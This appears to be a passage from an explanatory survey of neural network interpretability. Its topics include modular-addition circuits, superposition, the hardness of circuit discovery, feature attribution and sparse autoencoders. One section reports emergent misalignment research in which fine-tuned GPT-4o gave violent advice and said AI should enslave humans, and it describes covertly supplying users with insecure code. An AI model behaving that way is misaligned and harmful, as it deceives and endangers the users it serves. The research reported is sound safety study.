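The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because the force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, and its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data, leaving only the effect of distance to be worked out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose orbits depend noticeably on both masses, and the formula was again wrong.

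Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what the model had learned instead by training networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Predicting legal moves does not require telling such boards apart. The training still helped with other tasks. After fine-tuning, the transformer identified which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without the earlier training.

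These results show that prediction alone does not necessarily lead to the underlying law, but they do not show that it never does. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 ten force values for each of five solar systems. Most of the models' predictions were poor, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on questions unrelated to the new training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported an example in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any mention of the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. But it also gave harmful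 answers to ordinary questions, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Three controls help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have a similar effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it more obedient but not broadly hostile. The most informative control used the same flawed code, but the user asked for it, for example for teaching. This did not produce the effect either, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, since an assistant that secretly gives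 people flawed code is acting against them.

Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, a model learned to continue lists of numbers from answers written by a second model, which had been told to be evil. The training data left out these instructions, but numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. The trained model showed misalignment mostly when questions were formatted like the training data. Number lists from a model without such instructions had almost no effect.

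One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned to imitate from its original training text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that, in the original training text, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the model more misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. A search of a million web documents for the source of these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

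These interventions are good evidence that the features can cause the behaviour. They do not fully explain why fine-tuning strengthens those features, when a model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other answers.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no safety training. The evidence from the base model is less clear, however, because it answered every question with code. They had to put the questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and hostile answers can be hard to tell apart.

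Betley and colleagues tracked both behaviours during training, and their results suggest that stopping fine-tuning early is not a simple remedy. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved behaviour elsewhere while fitting the narrow task equally well. However, they could use the model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones would get misaligned answers afterwards.

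## What does a detailed explanation of a small network look like?

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network is of a transformer that does *modular addition*, which here means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 60 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network and worked out its method from its weights. Researchers call this kind of work *mechanistic interpretability*.

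The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 ReLU units and about 227,000 parameters. It reads two numbers and an equals sign as three tokens and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The input represents each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it shows that 8 comes after 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830.

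The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the other sums. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and Litman and Guo's training rule shortened the delay on a similar task.

### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network's vector for a contains the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Adding 113 to a number moves it exactly k full turns around the circle, so the network gets the remainder without dividing.

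Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

A third identity gives the score of each possible answer c:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

This score reaches its maximum, 1, when c is the correct answer.

For example, when k = 14, each step is 44.6 degrees. To add 2 and 3, we use their angles, 89.2 and 133.8 degrees. The cosines are 0.014 and −0.692, and the sines are 1.000 and 0.722. The first identity gives 0.014 × (−0.692) − 1.000 × 0.722 ≈ −0.73, and the second gives −0.68. These are the cosine and sine of 223 degrees, which is five steps of 44.6 degrees.

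One frequency is not enough. Eight steps make 356.8 degrees, almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 13 scores nearly as high as 5. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the scores for 2 + 3 are:

| Possible answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 13 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
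| 21 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 21 does, so the correct one wins clearly.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and internal values rose and fell in regular waves. Of the 56 frequencies possible in the vectors for the 113 numbers, only six were strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. A sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the scores across all sums and answers.

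Nanda and colleagues also changed the network, because a good fit does not prove that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the removed part was mostly noise. The hidden units affect the scores almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers removed those ten directions, the network did worse than guessing.

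The explanation was less complete for individual hidden units. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplications in the identities to the attention heads and hidden units together, but did not show how ReLUs help to produce them. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, used the same method, each with three or four frequencies that varied from run to run.

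### Before the sudden rise

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to study what happened before the jump in accuracy. They removed those frequencies from the scores at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training examples. For the first 1,400 passes, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising answers without using the circle.

Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training loss stayed flat, but the loss without the five frequencies rose. The network was coming to depend on rotation before its test loss improved. From about pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the remains of the memorised solution, and the test loss dropped suddenly only after that. The abrupt change in accuracy therefore followed thousands of passes of gradual change inside the network.

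The networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay. But these measurements use frequencies that researchers identified only in the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

A network trained on the same task can learn a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. They called the rotation method the *Clock*. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network always weighted both numbers equally, they found another method, which they called the *Pizza*.

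The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8 o'clock, exactly opposite. Both sums equal 4 on a 12-hour clock, since 7 + 9 = 16, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. That takes absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily, and no multiplication of one input by the other. The resulting score is

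$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which makes their sum hard to determine from the midpoint. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

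This weakness also provided a test. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. With one circle isolated, that formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. As this dependence increased, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks needing more of it before they switched.

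Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had circular vectors by Zhong and colleagues' strict measure. In other networks, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain.

### One method or several?

Later work found that the two methods are less distinct than they first appeared. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the ReLU units in networks with fixed attention do their part. Each unit responds to a wave with its own *phase*, or starting point, and passes on a wave with twice that phase. Together the units approximate an area under a curve, as in a calculus class, with each unit supplying one thin rectangle:

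$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\,\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The right-hand side is the Clock's score, apart from the factor of 2/3. In the full network, the distance factor from the Pizza method multiplies this score. But Yip and colleagues found that most units also carry a weaker wave at double the frequency, which helps exactly when the two inputs are nearly opposite. As a result, the Clock formula fitted the final scores of their main "Pizza" network better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86.

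In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that the values entering the hidden units of "Clock" networks fill a disc, just as midpoints do. In a pure Clock, those values would lie on the edge of a circle. They found the disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and the same pattern in hundreds of trained networks, and concluded that the pure Clock does not arise naturally. If so, the ReLU units do much of the combining that earlier accounts attributed to attention. The earlier findings about the circles and the formula for the output still hold.

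*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers both methods. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller divisors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a rough group. In the earlier example with 113, frequency 14 favours 5, 13 and 21, and the other frequencies rule out the wrong ones.

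This explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that, when the modulus is 113, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.1 per frequency. For a modulus a hundred times as large, nine frequencies are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly like the logarithm of the modulus.

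The description is general partly because it leaves out how a network computes each step, so two networks can fit it and still compute the steps differently. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers use every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Networks with learned vectors or another layer use only a few frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

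### Why training produces waves

Showing that waves solve the problem does not explain why gradient descent finds them. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) described the training process behind the Clock and the Pizza as an open problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a detailed answer for networks with one hidden layer. Each unit's random starting weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies, which compete during training. The frequency that wins is the one that starts with the best combination of size and alignment between the unit's incoming and outgoing waves.

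A small initial advantage can become a large one. Suppose two well-aligned waves start at sizes 0.011 and 0.010, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its size. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached 0.1, so a 10% lead has become tenfold. Different units end up with different frequencies and phases, and their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs. He and colleagues proved most of this for units that square their input, but their experiments used ReLUs.

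*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier analyses assumed part of what they set out to explain by writing the weights as sums of waves from the start. It instead derives the dominant waves from statistics of the training data, an approach that also applies to other tasks, such as XOR. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks built from cosine or square waves reach perfect accuracy as their width grows. This result concerns what such networks can compute rather than what they learn in training.

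### From explanation to proof

An explanation that captures how a network works should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations of 151 small transformers they had trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copying what they attend to.

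Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the explanation to avoid checking every input, and assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The table gives average results for three of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
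| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the attention and copying parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how each part works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because small unexplained errors add up. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points and five parts of the network could each change that lead by 1. The changes may mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't establish this has to allow for a total change of 5, which is more than the lead. Gross and colleagues identify such errors as a key obstacle to short proofs.

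Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. Their area formula was wrong by only 3–5% in their main network, but the lowest upper bound they could prove on that error without checking every sum was 48–70%, which is loose but not vacuous.

A failed proof can also reveal a gap in an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to 100 networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The explanation guaranteed an accuracy of nearly 100% for about half of them but gave no guarantee for the rest, many of which turned out to differ from the explanation in specific ways.

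*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that automate part of this work. They search for a small subset of a network's components that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs, but someone still has to work out what those components compute.

### What made the explanation possible

Because the researchers knew the function before they examined the network, they could compare its internal values with formulas for addition and recognise a correct intermediate step when they found one. The task also has so few inputs that they could record any unit's response to every sum in a 113-by-113 table, where the waves were easy to see.

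It also helped that mathematicians had long described modular addition as rotation around a circle, so sines and cosines were a natural way to describe the network's method. Zhong and colleagues could not explain the vectors that formed lines and complicated curves, which matched no known description, even though the task was the same.

Even under these conditions, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and later researchers revised their account of the hidden units. Language models have none of these advantages. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token inputs, and no one has a formula for which token should come next.

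## Why are large networks so much harder to explain?

Every part of a network's calculation is open to inspection, as Simon and colleagues stress, but the calculation is enormous and its parts depend on one another. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model applies 49 billion parameters to each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 1,550 years to work through a single token. They would then have a score for each of 128,000 possible next tokens, but they would not know why one scored highest.

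*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason besides scale. Large language models do things that smaller ones do not, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and no single theory covers these abilities. An explanation of a small model may therefore leave out the abilities that most need explaining in a large one.

The difficulty also depends on what people want from an explanation. They may want to predict what the network will do on new inputs, to know which parts caused an output, or to have a description short enough to follow. These aims can conflict. The full list of parameters predicts every output, but it is too long to follow. "The model makes verbs agree with their subjects" is short, but it leaves out which parts do this and when they fail. For modular addition, a description based on rotation around a circle came close to meeting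 all three aims, but no one has an equally good description of a whole language model.

### Five features in two dimensions

One source of difficulty is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen in a network that squeezes five numbers into two and then tries to restore all five:

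$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The five numbers in x stand for five features, some of which matter more to the loss than others. Each column of W is one feature's arrow in the plane. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the two most important, as perpendicular arrows. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

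Suppose each arrow in the pentagon is 1.203 long and each output has a bias of −0.447. The network then gives these outputs:

| Features with value 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature at full strength is recovered perfectly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear and feature 2, which is absent, seems to be present. But such collisions are rare when features are rarely active. Two or more features are active in 8% of inputs if each is active 10% of the time, and in 0.1% if each is active 1% of the time.

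The ReLU makes this arrangement worthwhile. Without it, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its arrow. The first sum falls when the network stores more features, and the second rises whenever two arrows overlap. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear network therefore never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing when only one feature is active, because the output is zero anyway. A negative bias can remove small positive overlaps too.

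The first hidden unit's value is how far an arrow reaches to the right. If the arrow for feature 1 points directly right, the five features give this unit the values 1.20, 0.37, −0.97, −0.97 and 0.37. A value of 0.37 could mean feature 2, feature 5, or feature 1 at about a third of its full strength. The unit has no single meaning, and identifying the active feature requires the values of both units.

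The two hidden units in this network aren't special, because the network would work equally well if all the arrows were rotated together. In layers where a ReLU acts on each unit separately, features are somewhat more likely to line up with individual units. Some do, especially in image classifiers, but Elhage and colleagues report that this seems rare in large language models.

A large layer has room for far more features than a plane does. In 7,168 dimensions, the size of DeepSeek-V4's vectors, every pair among ten million random directions will almost certainly overlap by less than a tenth. Even a complete list of the features' directions would not make the weights easy to read. In the pentagon, a later unit that reads feature 1 along its arrow also receives 0.45 from each of features 2 and 5. These extra connections may serve no purpose and exist only because the features share space.

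Elhage and colleagues knew the five features because they had chosen them. In a language model, researchers have to find the features without an agreed definition of the term. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would leave out useful ones that nobody has recognised yet. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, though they admit that this is slightly circular. They also say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

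### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, which is a part of the network that can produce a behaviour on its own. One behaviour can have many circuits. When its inputs are 0 or 1, the absolute-difference network outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If we make ten copies of each of its two hidden units, give every copy an output weight of 0.1, and treat any output above 0.05 as 1, one copy of each unit is enough to get every answer right. The enlarged network therefore contains 10 × 10 = 100 smallest circuits.

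These circuits differ only in which copy they use, so the choice hardly matters. But a network can also have explanations that differ in substance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Maxime Méloux and co-authors, who used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour and several interpretations of a single circuit. They also found that different algorithms could pass the same causal tests on one network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

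In larger networks, the circuit researchers find can depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. It cites a 2025 study in which a standard method for transformers found markedly different circuits when researchers only reworded the prompts. If both circuits pass the tests, those tests cannot show which one describes the network better.

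### Matching any algorithm to any network

A stricter test replaces part of one calculation with the corresponding part of another. Suppose a text introduces Juana and then Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". One possible algorithm notes whether the giver was the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Researchers look for the part of the model's internal values that might hold this fact, and replace it with the corresponding part from a text where Juana is the giver. If the model uses the algorithm, its answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi".

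The fact may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rearranges the internal values to gather the fact in one place. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of a match allows any reversible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this makes the test almost meaningless, because for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map gives a perfect match.

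The theorem assumes that different inputs lead to different values in every layer, and that each layer has values that produce any desired output. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. A map can then work like a lookup table that identifies the input from the internal values and gives what the algorithm would do. After the swap, the map supplies internal values that make the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, so the network does not have to.

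Sutter and colleagues tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the algorithm for the two names matched the models perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complicated enough map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

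The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, however, the maps also passed on examples not used to train them, so the possibility of overfitting does not remove the problem.

Requiring linear maps prevents such empty matches but relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks do not always do this, and they found no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. A useful control is to run the same test on an untrained network. If the algorithm matches that network too, the match provides little evidence about what training produced.

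### The cost of finding a circuit

Even with a precise definition of a good circuit, finding one can take too much computation. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20 units, far too many to test one by one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid such a search in feedforward networks.

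For many kinds of circuit, no efficient search method exists unless P equals NP. Finding a circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer on one input is NP-hard. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is even harder. In general, the search remains hard even if the network is shallow or if a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest is acceptable. Finding a small set of units whose removal changes an answer is also NP-hard.

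An easier task is to find a circuit that reproduces an answer and identify one unit it needs. You can do this by switching off units one after another until the answer changes, then switching the last one back on. For 512 units, this takes at most 512 runs. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary units, because the procedure guarantees only that one of them is needed. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search methods work for a similar reason. This would explain why the circuits these methods find are often too large and may fail on inputs that weren't tested.

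These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not rule out a method that works well on the networks people train. Finding the best parameters is also NP-hard, but gradient descent often finds good ones. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easy to find, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

They nevertheless argue that hardness "should not paralyze" attempts to interpret networks. For a single input, one can translate the search into a standard logic problem, and existing programs solve many large cases of that problem in practice. Some questions are manageable when they concern only a few units. For example, checking whether the network's answer stays the same whichever of 20 chosen units are removed takes about a million runs.

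### Scores for each input

A less demanding kind of explanation ignores the inside of the network and gives each input a score for its effect on the output. This is *feature attribution*, where "feature" means an input such as a pixel or a person's income. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the output for an example x with the average output over some baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. They are *complete*, which means that the scores Φⱼ add up to the difference:

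$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the baseline}$$

They are also *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

These properties sound reasonable, but they make the scores unreliable for questions about small changes to the input. With one input and a baseline of 0, the score is simply f(x) − f(0). Three small networks show the problem at x = 1:

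| Function | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − ½) | 1 | Output falls |
| 2x − 4·ReLU(x − ½) | 0 | Output falls twice as fast |

Suppose the output is the chance of getting a loan and x is the applicant's income. The first two scores are the same, although a higher income raises the chance in one case and lowers it in the other. The third score is zero, even though the output is most sensitive to x in that case.

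Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose a rule uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as one input increases. If the rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model whose output rises, it is right at most 10% of the time for some models whose output falls. In this worst-case sense, no rule based only on complete and linear scores is better than guessing. The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the region in question and a set of possible models that includes simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks meet the second condition.

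The proof relies on models built to make the scores fail, so the scores might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of several datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which way to change an input and whether the input mattered. Simpler methods based on the function's behaviour near the example sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing.

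Under different assumptions, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs act together. For example, the product x₁x₂ of two bits is 1 only when both are 1. Changing either bit from 1 to 0 then lowers the output by 1. The two separate effects add up to 2, but changing both bits also lowers the output by only 1. Giving the pair one score avoids this problem, and *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for such grouped scores.

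Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to find out whether a watermark affects an X-ray classifier, one can change the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. This answers the question for the images tested but does not show how the network uses the watermark.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

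To look inside language models, researchers first have to undo superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's values h as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. In its basic form, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + c), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + d$$

and training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

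The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity of the features. In the pentagon, a point on the arrow for feature 2 could also be a mixture of features 1 and 3. If every arrow has length 1, reaching the tip of arrow 2 with the mixture takes 1.62 of each feature, for a total of 3.24, while feature 2 alone takes 1, so the penalty favours the explanation with one feature.

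Researchers choose the number of possible features and the size of the penalty λ, and different choices can give different features. A larger penalty leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Whatever the reconstruction misses remains unexplained and may be important.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic used similar features to study the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its feedforward parts with components trained to imitate them using sparse features. For one prompt at a time, they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how features contribute to one another and to the output. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good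 evidence that the model used the intermediate step. Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that Anthropic also found similar circuits when it gave the model the same prompt in three languages.

The method gave Lindsey and co-authors satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even successful graphs leave out parts of the calculation. For example, they show what information attention moved between positions, but not why the model attended to those positions. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so a different wording may need a different graph.

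The choice of features can also affect the explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that such methods substitute simpler calculations for complicated ones that researchers only partly understand. The resulting circuits may therefore partly reflect the simpler calculations rather than the model.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that the replacement is not always necessary. It reports that circuits made of ordinary units in the feedforward parts of language models were as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 units were enough to control the model's behaviour. This is compatible with the evidence for superposition, because a small group of units can control one behaviour even if each unit also takes part in many others.

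### Networks trained to be easier to explain

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models that OpenAI trained with the vast majority of their weights set to zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes its role easier to trace. To find a circuit for a task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a target. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* quotes OpenAI as saying the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

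One of these circuits closes quotation marks in computer code. One unit detects that a quotation has begun, and another records whether its opening mark was single or double. Attention then carries this information to the end of the quotation, where the model has to produce the matching mark. Like the explanation of modular addition, this one describes individual units and connections, but the model it explains learned from real code.

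*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, from 2026, tests whether people can understand individual weights over all of the training data, rather than on one task. This matters because a part of a network can do different things on different inputs, so a part that helps close quotation marks may also have other roles. The study uses a language model to automate the work, which would otherwise be far too slow.

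The main drawback is that setting weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable. The researchers also had not found a way to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A summary post by one of them, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, says that the method will probably never be practical for directly training the most capable models. Researchers could still use sparse models to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. But ordinary models may use different circuits for the same task, so researchers would need to test any explanation again in those models.

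### How much explanation is enough?

The ambitious view is that researchers should try to reverse engineer the whole calculation. *OpenAI Researchers Train Weight Sparse Transformers to Expose Interpretable Circuits* (2025) quotes OpenAI describing this as the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a reason for urgency in April 2025 when he called the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*).

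Only a complete explanation could show that a model will not behave in a certain way. A partial explanation can reveal one cause of bad behaviour, but another may lie in the part it leaves out. Gross and colleagues had this difficulty even in their proofs about tiny transformers.

The pragmatic view is that an explanation only has to be good enough for a particular use. Adolfi and colleagues take this position when they ask for short descriptions that help people predict or control a network in some limited way. On this view, it matters less that several circuits fit the same behaviour, provided that each correctly predicts the effects of the changes people want to make. In the work on emergent misalignment, for example, researchers could adjust the behaviour through a few features without explaining the rest of the model.

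Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has moved towards this view. In 2025 his team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting harmful requests unlike those in training. Later that year, the team announced that it was giving up on complete reverse engineering to concentrate on problems where it could measure progress. The detection result is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders for that task, but weaker evidence against complete reverse engineering, which might succeed with better tools.

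The disagreement partly depends on whether people can tell when a partial explanation has failed. For a narrow question, such as whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, they can compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. That is harder when the question is how a model would act in an untested situation. The case for the ambitious view is strongest for such questions, but current methods are also furthest from answering them. Commenting on leogao's post (2025) about the sparse models, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two units and two attention channels.
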